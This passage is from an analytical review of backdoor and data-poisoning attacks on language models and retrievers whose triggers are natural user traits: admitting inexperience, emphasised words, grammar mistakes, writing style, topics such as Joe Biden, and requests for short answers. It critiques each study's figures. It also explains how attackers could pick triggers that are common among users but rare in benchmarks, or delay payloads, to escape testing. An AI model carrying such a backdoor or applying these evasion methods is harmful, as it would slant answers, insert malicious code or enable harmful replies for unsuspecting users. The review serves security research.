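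It is less clear what the models were matching. They may have learned the idea of a user who can't program, or they may have learned to add the payload after any personal remark at the end of a request. HumanEval problems normally contain no remarks about the user, so either rule would produce the same table, with the payload added for all five new wordings and for none of the plain problems. A control with an unrelated closing sentence, such as "I am in a hurry", would have told the two apart.

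### What the zero exposure rate leaves out

The same gap affects the exposure rate. Zero payloads in 164 plain requests is a good result as far as it goes, although a sample of that size is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8% (at 95% confidence). The bigger problem is which requests went into the sample. Wu and Sang used only plain benchmark problems and report no tests on near misses, such as:

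- "My students cannot write code."
- "I cannot write code in Rust, but I know Python well."
- "I have written Python for ten years."

A teacher or a working programmer could easily write one of these, and they are the people the attacker wants to avoid. The omission is more serious because the backdoor also responds to paraphrases, which gives it many more near misses than a backdoor that responds to only one exact sentence. The attacker cannot tell which of those near misses would activate it just from seeing that plain requests never do.

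Other experiments have included this kind of test. Souly and colleagues measured what they call near-trigger accuracy. If x″ is a request with a similar-looking but different trigger, then

near-trigger accuracy = 1 − E[ **1**(payload appears in LLM(x″)) ]

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions unless a trigger was present. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high, so the model had learned the particular trigger rather than just detecting something unusual in the prompt. This is encouraging for an attacker who uses a fixed string, but it is little evidence about triggers defined by meaning, where a near miss may share almost every word with the real trigger, or none.

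*BadSkill* (2026) hides backdoors in small models bundled with add-on "skills" for AI agents. Its test of ordinary behaviour includes negative controls and difficult non-triggers (requests that nearly match the trigger) kept out of training. Accuracy fell by at most 4.2 percentage points after poisoning, and more than half of the combinations of model and skill kept a perfect score. That score pools easy and difficult requests, so it could hide a higher error rate on the difficult ones, but the test is still stricter than one that uses only plain problems.

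### Can 50 samples pollute a whole dataset?

The paper claims that a backdoor can spread from one model to another. A developer collects training data from the internet, accidentally including a few poisoned examples, and fine-tunes a model on it. When someone later triggers the backdoor, the payload searches the local machine for training data and poisons that too, so the next model trained there would be far more heavily compromised. Wu and Sang say that about 50 samples are enough to start this process.

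What they measured was the first step, the ASR after training on very small amounts of poison:

| Poisoning rate | Approximate number of examples | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | Code Llama 7B | StarCoder2 3B / 7B / 15B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.3% | 54 | 4.33% | 0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.5% | 90 | 37.68% | 29.63% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 1% | 180 | 57.74% | 46.22% | 0% / 3.66% / 6.71% |

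The "50 samples" figure is based on one of the five models and an attack success rate of 4.33%. Wu and Sang mention 1,000 triggered inferences, but the percentages are consistent with ten answers to each of the 164 problems, in which case 4.33% would be 71 of 1,640 answers.

The claim could hold despite a low ASR, because the payload has to run only once. If each triggered request had an independent 4.33% chance of producing the payload, it would be more likely than not to appear within 16 requests. The later steps are less plausible. Someone has to type the trigger, run the resulting program on a machine that holds training data, and then train a new model on the altered files. People who fine-tune code models rarely say that they cannot write code. Other users might, but they would normally run the programs on their own computers, which hold no training data. Wu and Sang infer the final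 outcome from their results at high poisoning rates and report no second round of training.

The table doesn't show whether the number of poisoned examples matters or their share of the dataset, because the dataset was always the same size and the two rose together. Souly and colleagues varied them separately and found that the number mattered most. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned examples. If the number also matters most for these models, 180 examples would work about as well in a much larger dataset, and the percentages make the attack look harder than it is.

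Other backdoors in code models have worked with less poisoned data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports an ASR of 100% for every attack tested, even at 1% poisoning, where Wu and Sang's five models ranged from 0% to 57.74%. Wu and Sang's low results at that rate therefore don't reflect a general limit on poisoning code models. The attacks differ in their triggers and payloads, though, so the comparison doesn't show that a user's admission of inexperience is an especially difficult trigger.

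### From a sentence to a skill level

All these numbers describe what happens after a user has made the admission. How many novices would make it is another matter, and Wu and Sang did not measure it. The share of novices whom the backdoor reaches is

P(trigger | novice) × ASR

If 3% of novices say that they can't program, a backdoor with a 100% attack success rate (ASR) still doesn't affect the other 97%. A backdoor that also responds to paraphrases reaches more novices, but only those who mention their inexperience in some form. To reach the others, the model would have to infer skill from the request itself.

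The diagram of the attack suggests that kind of inference. The expert in it never claims expertise, but asks for a heap sort, a sorting method that a beginner is unlikely to know by name. The experiments contain nothing similar. The diagram also puts the novice's admission at the start of the message, whereas Wu and Sang put it at the end by default in their experiments and report no results for other positions. No novices or experts took part. Wu and Sang added the trigger sentences to benchmark problems, which read like exam questions rather than requests from someone who needs a program and doesn't know how to ask for it.

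The experiments show that a model can produce malicious code in response to an ordinary English sentence and its paraphrases. Wu and Sang assume, but did not test, that sparing experts lets the attack continue for longer. They did not show the output to anyone or compare a selective backdoor with one that attacks everybody. Separate studies have looked at whether developers accept poisoned code.

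### Newer models

These results come from the 2024 preprint. The figures may differ in Wu and Sang's 2025 journal version, which has almost the same title. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same kind of trigger on a newer model.

Work on related backdoors suggests that the numbers would change. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies coding agents, which work through tasks in many steps and can run tools. Its backdoors stayed dormant in ordinary use, reliably produced the attacker's chosen tool calls when triggered, and also worked in unfamiliar code repositories. But fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples was not enough to make them reliable in modern models with heavy post-training. Fine-tuning also reduced clean performance at first, though brief further training restored most or all of it.

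That makes accidental poisoning, as in the 50-sample scenario, less plausible for current models than for the ones Wu and Sang tested. It is much less reassuring about a model that an attacker has trained deliberately and put up for download. The possible damage has also grown. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoored assistant that uses its tools to send out personal information gathered over earlier chats, which could harm users even if they never run a program the model wrote.

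## Writing habits as triggers: emphasis marks, grammar errors and style

Wu and Sang's backdoor misses novices who don't say they are novices. A trigger based on writing habits doesn't require users to say anything about themselves. For example, someone who makes grammar mistakes tends to make them whatever the request is about.

### An emphasised word

Jin and colleagues designed their attack, SABER, for a small model that reads a programming task and lists the steps of a solution in English. A separate code generator then turns the steps into a program. This arrangement helped the code generators of 2024, but current models usually do their own reasoning. It also lets an attacker indirectly influence a code generator they cannot alter, if people download the poisoned small model and pair it with that generator.

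The trigger is a word emphasised with asterisks, and the payload is a reversed comparison in the model's reasoning. If a user asks for the largest number in a list and emphasises a word this way, the model writes steps that keep a number whenever it is smaller than the one currently kept, so a program that follows them returns the smallest.

In SABER, the attacker uses CodeBERT, an older model of code and English, to choose which word to mark. The attacker puts the comparison to be reversed, such as "greater than", in front of the request and scores how strongly CodeBERT links each word to it. The scores come from the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word in a text contributes when the model processes another word. The attacker then marks the top-scoring word with asterisks in the poisoned training example. In a request for the maximum of a list, that word is "maximum".

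Users don't know these scores, so they trigger the backdoor only if they happen to emphasise the right word. Jin and colleagues show this by marking four different words, one at a time, in the same request. Marking "maximum" reversed the comparison, while marking "Return", "element" or "assign" left the reasoning correct. This is probably because the training data paired reversed comparisons with asterisks around the top-scoring words, so the model never learned to connect a marked "element" with a reversal.

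The model may have learned that link in general, or it may have memorised a short list of marked words. "Maximum" was the marked word in 40 of the generated triggers and "largest" in 23, which could be enough for memorisation. "Write" was third with 20, although it has nothing to do with comparing and hardly anyone would emphasise it. The attention scores therefore don't always identify a word that a real user would stress.

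The backdoor probably affects few people. Jin and colleagues say that users often emphasise words with asterisks, but they give no figure. The request must also involve a comparison that the model can reverse, which was true of only 754 of the 9,000 training examples. Suppose 10% of requests qualify, 5% of users emphasise a word with asterisks, and half of those emphasise the word that triggers the backdoor. With an attack success rate of 80%, the payload appears in 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2% of requests. Those users would often notice, since a program that returns the smallest number instead of the largest fails the first time anyone tries it, but they would probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

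### A lead of one prompt

Jin and colleagues compared SABER with two older attacks that use a nonsense token as the trigger. RIPPLe inserts the token once and BadPre inserts it three times. The two test sets contain 164 and 178 programming problems, but the ASRs rest on only 21 and 22 of them. The number of successful prompts is in brackets:

| Test set and poisoning rate | RIPPLe | BadPre | SABER |
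|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-CoT, 1% | 4.76% (1) | 47.62% (10) | 14.29% (3) |
| HumanEval-CoT, 2% | 42.86% (9) | 47.62% (10) | 47.62% (10) |
| HumanEval-CoT, 4% | 76.19% (16) | 71.43% (15) | 52.38% (11) |
| HumanEval-CoT, 6% | 47.62% (10) | 76.19% (16) | 80.95% (17) |
| OpenEval-CoT, 1% | 4.55% (1) | 36.36% (8) | 4.55% (1) |
| OpenEval-CoT, 2% | 31.82% (7) | 36.36% (8) | 13.64% (3) |
| OpenEval-CoT, 4% | 63.64% (14) | 68.18% (15) | 59.09% (13) |
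| OpenEval-CoT, 6% | 59.09% (13) | 68.18% (15) | 72.73% (16) |

SABER leads only at 6% poisoning, where it beats BadPre by one prompt on each test set. At 4%, it does worse than both older attacks on both sets. The headline figure of 80.95% is 17 out of 21 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 60% to 92%.

Results seem to vary at least as much between training runs as between attacks. RIPPLe's count on HumanEval-CoT falls from 16 to 10 when the poisoning rate rises from 4% to 6%, and more poison should not weaken an attack that much. Jin and colleagues list a single random seed and report no repeated runs. The results support the claim that, with enough poisoned examples, an emphasised word can work about as well as a nonsense token, but they don't show that it works better.

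At the 6% setting, the attacker poisoned 540 examples, or 72% of the 754 that were suitable. Anyone who checked only the comparison problems in the dataset would find most of them wrong.

There is no exposure rate for SABER. To show that the poisoned model still behaves normally, Jin and colleagues report how closely the wording of its reasoning matches reference answers. The payload, a reversed comparison, changes only a word or two in a list of steps and hardly affects this score, so the score can't rule out that the payload appears without the trigger.

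The effect on the finished programs is unclear too. The instruction-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B solved 124 of the 164 HumanEval problems with reasoning from the clean model and 122 with reasoning from the poisoned one. None of the DeepSeek and Qwen code generators lost more than six problems. Jin and colleagues present the small drop as a sign of stealth, but they don't make clear whether these prompts contained the marked words. If they did, and the poisoned model reversed 17 comparisons, about a dozen correct programs should have broken. Either the prompts lacked the trigger, in which case the test provides little evidence about the attack, or the code generators mostly ignored the reversed step.

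### What three reviewers noticed

Three graduate students who knew Python well looked for poisoned examples in a mixture from three attacks, BadPre, RIPPLe and SABER. They had heard an introduction to backdoors but did not know what these triggers looked like. They caught all of the BadPre examples and 85.71% of the RIPPLe examples, but only 3.17% of the SABER examples.

That last figure is 2 detections in 63 judgements, one each by two of the three students. Jin and colleagues describe giving out groups of 14 samples, but the individual rates of 0%, 4.76% and 4.76% only make sense if each student judged 21 SABER examples. They also don't report what share of clean examples the students wrongly marked as poisoned. If that share was also 3%, the two detections were probably guesses.

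The study made the asterisks harder to suspect, because the students also saw the same prompts with a nonsense token, which was a much more obvious sign of poisoning. The illustrations of the poisoned samples show only the prompts. Someone checking real training data would also see the answers, which pair "maximum" with "less than", and a careful reader could spot that without suspecting the asterisks.

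The students spent an average of 21 minutes on SABER's examples, compared with 13.67 on RIPPLe's and 9.67 on BadPre's. Jin and colleagues report that the differences are statistically significant at p < 0.01, using a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the order of the values in two groups. But they had only three times for each attack, and with groups that small the exact test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1.

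The paper's table and text give different results for SABER against an automatic filter that deletes words that make a sentence less fluent. In the table, filtering lowered SABER's ASR from 80.95% to 61.90% on HumanEval-CoT and from 72.73% to 63.64% on OpenEval-CoT. In the text, it fell from 81.82% to 77.27% and from 76.19% to 57.14%, respectively. The text also refers to 100% poisoning where the table has 6%. The percentages in the text fit 22 prompts for HumanEval-CoT and 21 for OpenEval-CoT, the reverse of every other result, so they may come from an earlier run with the two sets swapped. In the table, SABER again leads BadPre by one prompt on HumanEval-CoT after filtering, and they tie on OpenEval-CoT.

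### Grammar mistakes that call up the attacker's text

An asterisk is a choice, but a grammar mistake usually isn't. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, used mistakes as the trigger in a dense retriever, the part of a search engine or chatbot that finds relevant documents. A dense retriever turns the query q and each passage p into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by the score

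s(q, p) = E<sub>q</sub>(q) · E<sub>p</sub>(p)

where E<sub>q</sub> and E<sub>p</sub> are the two encoders that produce the numbers. Training raises the score of each question with its correct passage and lowers its scores with other passages.

The attacker first adds grammar mistakes to some of the training questions and to the passages that answer them. Each question keeps its correct passage, so someone checking the answers would find none wrong, but the retriever learns to match ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages. The attacker then plants passages containing similar mistakes in the document collection. When a user writes an ungrammatical question, some of these passages appear in the results, even though they are unrelated to the question.

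Long and colleagues copied 27 types of mistake from essays by learners of English, with roughly the frequencies found there. They poisoned 20% of the training set. The figure of 0.048% in their summary refers to the planted documents, which were 10,000 out of 21 million passages from Wikipedia. An attack counts as successful here if at least one planted passage appears in the top five results:

| Question set | Questions without added mistakes | Questions with mistakes |
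|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.53% | 18.92% |
| WebQuestions | 0.30% | 12.50% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.43% | 8.79% |
| TriviaQA | 0.79% | 41.89% |
| SQuAD | 1.46% | 52.22% |

Some of the effect might occur without a backdoor, since any retriever could rate two badly written texts as slightly similar. The main experiment doesn't test an unpoisoned retriever on faulty questions, but a smaller experiment with another retriever, Contriever, does. The planted passages reached its top five results for 1.56% of faulty questions before poisoning and 8.86% afterwards, so most of the effect in that test came from the backdoor.

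How well the attack works depends heavily on a choice that the attacker doesn't make. During training, the developer has to pick the wrong passages whose scores should go down. These can be the answers to other training questions, or "hard negatives", which are passages that resemble the question but don't answer it. On WebQuestions the choice made this difference:

| Wrong passages used for each question | With mistakes | Without |
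|---|---|---|
| 127 answers to other questions | 3.45% | 0.10% |
| 127 answers to other questions and 128 hard negatives | 12.50% | 0.30% |
| 128 hard negatives | 59.94% | 14.47% |

Long and colleagues explain that when the wrong passages are answers to other questions, the attacker has poisoned some of them. The retriever therefore also sees faulty passages that don't match a faulty question, which weakens the association between the two. Hard negatives come almost entirely from clean text, so they do little to weaken it. In the last row, the backdoor works on most faulty questions, but it also shows planted passages to one in seven users who made no mistake, so someone would soon notice.

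Some types of mistake worked better than others. When Long and colleagues built backdoors around one type at a time, again on WebQuestions, wrong verb forms succeeded 20.37% of the time and wrong prepositions only 2.22%. Replacing words with synonyms, which isn't a mistake, succeeded 20.18% of the time. "Grammar errors" is therefore a loose description of the trigger, and the retriever may have learned something closer to unusual wording.

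Nobody knows how many real searches would trigger the backdoor. Long and colleagues found no data on mistakes in search queries, but cite figures of 13.5 mistakes per 100 words in emails and 39 in social media posts. In the learners' essays, about 6% of words contained an error. If each word in a seven-word question has an independent 6% chance of being wrong, the probability of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.94⁷, or 35%. At the email rate it is 64%, so most such questions would contain the trigger. Many people also search with a few keywords instead of a sentence, and the experiments don't test whether those searches trigger the backdoor.

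The trigger is easy to remove if someone thinks to reword the questions. In a smaller version of the experiment, ChatGPT reworded the questions containing errors before the search, and the attack success rate fell from 6.59% to 0.10%.

### Writing style

Attackers can also use a text's overall style as the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) dates triggers based on style and sentence structure to 2021, when the targets were mainly models that sort text into categories. In *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026), Wei, Fan and colleagues apply the idea to models that write replies. Their attack, BadStyle, uses a language model to rewrite ordinary requests in a chosen style, and the payload is a sentence recommending the attacker's website.

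Wei and colleagues tried six styles as triggers: biblical, Shakespearean, poetic, informal, legal and step-by-step. In their scenario, the attacker submits the styled text, for instance as a support ticket that a company's assistant will process. Few people use the first three styles by accident, but many write in the other three, so customers could set off a backdoor tied to one of those themselves.

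The researchers trained four models on general instructions, with 20% poisoning, and then tested them on 200 customer support tickets, a kind of text that the models had not seen during the attack. Each cell gives the ASR followed by the exposure rate:

| Style | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4 14B | DeepSeek 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical | 100.0% / 1.0% | 100.0% / 2.5% | 97.0% / 1.5% | 99.0% / 1.5% |
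| Informal | 92.0% / 3.0% | 90.5% / 9.5% | 81.5% / 9.5% | 87.0% / 2.0% |
| Legal | 88.0% / 11.0% | 90.0% / 73.5% | 97.5% / 13.0% | 94.5% / 16.5% |
| Ordered steps | 100.0% / 3.5% | 97.5% / 2.5% | 86.5% / 10.5% | 95.0% / 36.5% |

The biblical style is the most reliable trigger. The legal style works nearly as well on styled tickets, but with it Llama also produced the advertisement on 147 of the 200 ordinary tickets, so a company that deployed this model would quickly notice the problem.

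The results only partly fit the idea that everyday styles cause false activations and unusual ones don't, because some of the backdoors were imprecise. Poetry had a higher average exposure rate (8.8%) than informal writing (6.0%). A fixed sentence about watching a film, which Wei and colleagues included for comparison, had an exposure rate of 36.5% on Llama, even though support tickets are unlikely to contain it.

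The exposure rate also depends on the setting. For the legal style on Llama, it was 13.0% on general instructions and 73.5% on support tickets. For the comparison attack, which used ChatGPT's ordinary rewriting style as its trigger, it rose from 2.0% to 73.5% on Mistral and from 11.5% to 97.5% on DeepSeek. This may be because support tickets tend to be polite and formal, which brings them closer to both styles. An attacker who releases a model without knowing where people will use it can't predict how often the backdoor will misfire.

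It is also unclear whether human writing would set off these backdoors. Llama 3.1 wrote the styled text for both training and testing, so the "informal" text is Llama's version of informal writing. The poisoned models may have learned to respond to features of Llama's writing that have little to do with the style. The test with ChatGPT's rewriting shows that this can happen to some extent. Models learned to respond to text that ChatGPT had rewritten without a named style, although less reliably (17.0–60.5% of the time on general instructions). A test on informal messages written by people would have helped.

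The high ASRs also depend on the attacker controlling training. Wei and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewards the payload on styled requests and penalises it elsewhere. Without that term, the informal style worked on general instructions 8.0% of the time on Llama and 59.0–69.0% on the other three models. Someone who can only plant poisoned examples in another developer's data would be limited to these lower rates.

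More capable models might recognise styles more precisely. In another experiment, Wei and colleagues gave unmodified models the rule in hidden instructions, with a few examples. On support tickets, the legal style had an exposure rate of 26.5% with GPT-3.5 and 0.0% with GPT-4, at nearly the same ASR. GPT-4 had no false activations for any of the six styles. Trained backdoors may not improve in the same way, because the model has to learn the rule from poisoned data instead of following a written one.

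The attacker doesn't have to add a trigger to requests, even in testing. In *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026) describe an attack from *When Clean Queries Become Triggers* that responds to linguistic features ordinary requests already have. They also mention an attack that responds when users ask for a certain output length or language.

### Common triggers are harder to hide

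Long and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger that occurs too often would expose the attack. *The Model Plants the Trigger*, in which the trigger word appears in the model's own answers, recommends a word that rarely comes up in ordinary conversation, so that the backdoor doesn't activate by accident. It uses "dormant", which is uncommon but easy to bring up on purpose because it applies to volcanoes, bank accounts and biology.

 

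Everyday words are far more frequent. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) targets code searches that contain "given", "file" or "get", each of which occurs in 6–8% of queries. Some arithmetic shows what such frequencies mean for an attacker. Suppose that the ASR is 90%, that the payload never appears without the trigger, and that a tester recognises the payload on sight:

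| Share of requests with the trigger | Payloads per million requests | Chance that 164 test requests reveal it | Chance that 1,000 reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90 | 1.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 14% | 59% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 77% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

A test the size of HumanEval would probably miss a trigger that occurs in one request in a thousand, but would almost certainly catch one that occurs in one request in twenty.

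*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026) proves a related limit for models that classify molecules. If a backdoored model behaves exactly like the original whenever the trigger is absent, then

error on clean tests ≤ original model's error + share of clean test inputs that contain the trigger and need a different answer from the payload

The argument doesn't depend on chemistry. A rare trigger guarantees that clean performance barely changes, and a common one removes the guarantee.

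Attackers can make a backdoor harder to discover by using a stricter trigger, but it will then activate less often. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, backdoors triggered by a single word misfired on 0.8–1.2% of 5,000 ordinary requests. Requiring two words together reduced this to 0.2–0.3%, and the attack success rate stayed above 94%. An extreme case is the backdoor in *You Are the Trigger*, which responds to one speaker's voice. On one speech recognition model, it worked on 90.2% of that speaker's recordings and misfired on 1.7% of other people's.

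An attacker can also delay the payload. Imu and colleagues describe backdoors that use everyday words as triggers, count them, and stay inactive until a waiting period has passed. A short test could then include the trigger many times without revealing the backdoor.

The calculation above also assumes that test requests resemble real ones, and they often don't. Benchmark problems contain few personal remarks, emphasised words or grammar mistakes. An attacker can therefore choose a habit that is common among users but rare in benchmarks, so that the backdoor affects many people but rarely shows up in tests. This mismatch can also work against the attacker. On Mistral, the legal style misfired on 0.5% of general instructions, which looks safe, but on 11.0% of the support tickets.

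## Topics and settings as triggers

A backdoor can also respond to what users ask for, however they word it. The trigger might be a question about a certain politician, a request for a short answer or a problem that comes up in one line of work. A filter that searches for odd words won't detect these triggers.

### A hidden instruction for one topic

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, gave this kind of attack its best-known form. On one topic, the backdoored model answers as if the user had added an instruction of the attacker's choosing. Let x be the request, p the hidden instruction (the "virtual prompt"), X<sub>t</sub> the set of all requests on the chosen topic, and ⊕ the joining of two texts. The model M then behaves as follows:

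M(x) = the response to x ⊕ p, if x belongs to X<sub>t</sub>

M(x) = the response to x, otherwise

In the main example, the topic is Joe Biden and the instruction is to describe him negatively. Someone who asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan gets what a normal model would write if asked for a negative analysis. The instruction does not appear in the user's prompt or in the training data. The poisoned examples pair ordinary questions about Biden with slanted answers, and the model learns the slant that the answers share.

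Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca 7B, an early chat model trained on about 52,000 instructions. They replaced 1% of those (520 examples) and then asked the model 200 new questions on each topic. ChatGPT judged which answers were negative:

| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, openly told to be negative | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
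| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |

The backdoor had more effect than writing the instruction into the request. Alpaca followed such instructions poorly, but the poisoned answers it was trained on came from a stronger OpenAI model that followed them well. When openly told to be negative, the OpenAI model gave negative answers 44.0%, 76.5% and 34.0% of the time, and the backdoored Alpaca came close to matching those rates.

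The 44.5% rate is well below the attack success rates above 90% in other experiments, but some questions, such as which president Biden served under, cannot be answered negatively. That probably explains why the effect stopped growing at about 520 poisoned examples. Far fewer examples still produced a large shift, with 26% of the answers about Biden negative after 26 examples and about 40% after 52.

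Inserting code was harder. When the trigger topic was Python programming and the payload was a harmless extra line of code, the line appeared in 39.6% of answers to the HumanEval problems. This backdoor was less effective on the 13-billion-parameter Alpaca than on the 7-billion one, but larger models were not less susceptible to slanted opinions. In a separate series of models with up to 65 billion parameters, the share of negative answers about Biden rose from 33.0% in the smallest to 40.5% in the largest.

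The method also has a legitimate use. Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca to answer maths problems as if users had asked it to think step by step, and its accuracy rose from 5.5% to 15.5%.

### Nearby topics and common ones

Yan and colleagues tested whether their attacks also affected topics related to the target, which few of these experiments do. They chose nine related topics for each target and asked the poisoned model about 200 questions on each. After the attack on Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0.0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36.0%. The largest change followed the attack on OpenAI, when negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. That is about eleven more answers, and with 27 comparisons one difference of that size could be chance. The payload meant for Python questions appeared in 3.0% of answers to Java questions.

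These results show that the model can distinguish one politician or company from another. They are weaker evidence that it recognises a topic, because questions about Joe Biden nearly always contain his name. Questions that call him "the 46th president", or that concern events in which he played a minor part, would test whether the trigger is the topic or his name.

Anyone who asks about the topic sets off the backdoor, including journalists and researchers who know it well. Yan and colleagues did not measure how often people ask, but Alpaca's original training data allows a rough estimate. Seven of its 52,002 instructions mention Biden and 131 concern Python. If users' requests had the same mix, then at the measured rates a million requests would produce about 60 slanted answers about Biden and about 1,000 Python answers with the extra line. A language model wrote those instructions, so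 they may not resemble real requests, and a coding assistant would receive a far higher share of Python requests.

Those 131 examples also weakened the attack. Yan and colleagues held the poisoned Python examples at 0.5% of the training data (about 260) and varied the number of clean ones:

| Clean Python examples | Answers containing the payload |
|---|---|
| None | 29.3% |
| 0.25% (the original data) | 17.1% |
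| 0.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 1.2% |

Clean examples about Biden had a similar but smaller effect, lowering the share of negative answers from 44.5% to 13.0%. This directly supports the theoretical argument that a condition common in clean data makes a poor trigger. For a popular topic, the number of poisoned documents needed may therefore rise with dataset size, instead of staying nearly constant as Souly and colleagues found, because a larger dataset contains more ordinary answers on the topic.

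### Are topics better triggers than fixed words?

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* compares the two directly. It assumes that the attacker builds the model, and so doesn't need to keep the poisoned share of the data small. The attacker's aim may be to sway public opinion. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on the same three topics, with poisoned examples making up 5%, 33%, 50% or 100% of the training data. Three methods used the topic alone as the trigger, while the other two also required the request to contain chosen words, such as "honestly" or "btw". GPT-5-nano then scored the negativity of each answer, and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. The untouched model scored 0.13.

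| Method | Trigger | Average score when the aim was negativity |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Topic | 0.29 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 |
| EmbedX | Fixed words | 0.22 |
| Composite Backdoor Attack | Fixed words | 0.21 |

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In a second version of each attack, the slanted answer followed a normal one. This raised virtual prompt injection to 0.48 and left the other methods unchanged or slightly weaker.

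The researchers conclude that topic triggers are generally better at producing negative answers. Most of that advantage comes from virtual prompt injection, and they suggest a reason unrelated to triggers. Its training answers came from GPT-4, while the other two topic methods used answers from Llama itself.

Ordinary fine-tuning and DPO also did worse than their highest scores suggest. Ordinary fine-tuning scored between 0.11 and 0.17 whenever the training data included normal examples, about the same as the untouched model. It reached 0.24 for abortion, 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI only when every training example was poisoned. Nothing in that training would limit the negativity to one topic, so the model may have become negative about everything. DPO's highest score, 0.61 for Biden, came from a model whose accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had fallen from 46% to 21%.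 Random guessing gives 25%, so the training had badly damaged the model's general ability.

The experiments don't show whether the negativity spread to other topics, because the researchers asked only about the target topics. MMLU measures knowledge, so it wouldn't detect a change in tone. The researchers also don't report how often users raise the target topics. The comparison therefore shows that a model's builder can slant its answers on a topic, but not that a topic is a stronger trigger than a fixed word.

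Attempts to make the model more positive barely changed the scores, with a best result of 0.10 against 0.13 for the unmodified model. The researchers point out that Llama was already positive about these topics and was less likely to produce slanted praise. The scale may also partly explain the result, because it runs from no negativity to extreme negativity, so a neutral answer and a glowing one could both score close to zero. Yan and colleagues instead sorted answers into positive, neutral and negative, and found that a backdoor raised the share of positive answers about abortion from 35.5% to 73.0%.

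The researchers also tried two ways of removing the backdoors. CROW, which retrains the model so that its internal activity changes more smoothly from layer to layer, left virtual prompt injection about as strong as before, with average scores of 0.39 and 0.44 for its two versions. It also reduced accuracy on MMLU. CleanGen, which replaces suspicious words with those a second model would choose, brought the scores of nearly every attack back to about 0.13 without reducing MMLU accuracy. However, the second model was the original Llama from before poisoning, which someone who downloads a suspect model may not have.

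A model's behaviour can vary by topic even when nobody is known to have planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that the released model DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt touched on subjects that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. According to eSecurity Planet's *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, about 19% of the code was vulnerable with neutral prompts, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. This pattern resembles a topic backdoor that produces insecure code, but it could also be a side effect of training, so a difference between topics justifies investigating a model but doesn't prove an attack.

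### Requests for a short answer

Whatever the topic, users often say what form the answer should take. He, Jiang and colleagues turned such requests into triggers in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (2024, published by the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2025). Their main trigger is any request to limit the answer's length, whether the user asks for a brief answer or sets an exact number of tokens. They also tried requests to limit the number of sentences or paragraphs, to answer in French, and to use the active voice.

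They fine-tuned three models on 2,000 examples from a public dataset, with varying amounts of poison. With the length limit as the trigger, the ASRs were:

| Model | 0.5% poisoned | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 15.4% | 57.5% | 92.9% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.2% | 38.1% | 84.2% | 91.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.0% | 59.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% |

Here the ASR is the share of harmful questions, asked with a length limit, that the model agreed to answer instead of refusing. The payload therefore appears only when a request contains both a length limit and a harmful question. Someone who asks for a short summary of a news article notices nothing. The payload goes to people who want harmful material, and the victims are whoever they use it against. If 10% of requests set a length limit and one request in a thousand is harmful, the payload appears in 0.10 × 0.001 × 0.943 of requests,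 or about 94 per million.

A second payload does reach ordinary users, because it makes the model do worse work whenever someone limits the length. At 5% poisoning, the model's step-by-step reasoning on maths problems became much worse under the limit and stayed close to normal without it. Its writing quality fell less under the limit, but also dropped slightly without one. At the same invented frequency, this backdoor would affect one request in ten. Many users would probably blame the short format, which could also explain a poor answer from a clean model.

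He and colleagues give no figures on how often people limit the length. They argue that users do so to save money, since OpenAI charged for GPT-4 by the token. This reason applies to developers who pay per token, but not to people with a monthly subscription. The French version has a more clearly defined group of victims, people who want answers in French.

The models learned more than a fixed phrase. When the researchers translated the requests into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning, GPT-3.5's ASR fell only from 94.3% to 88.0%. The comparison with two older attacks, which reached 34.8% and 53.3% on GPT-3.5, is less informative because He and colleagues tested them with the same varied length requests instead of the fixed phrases those attacks normally use as triggers.

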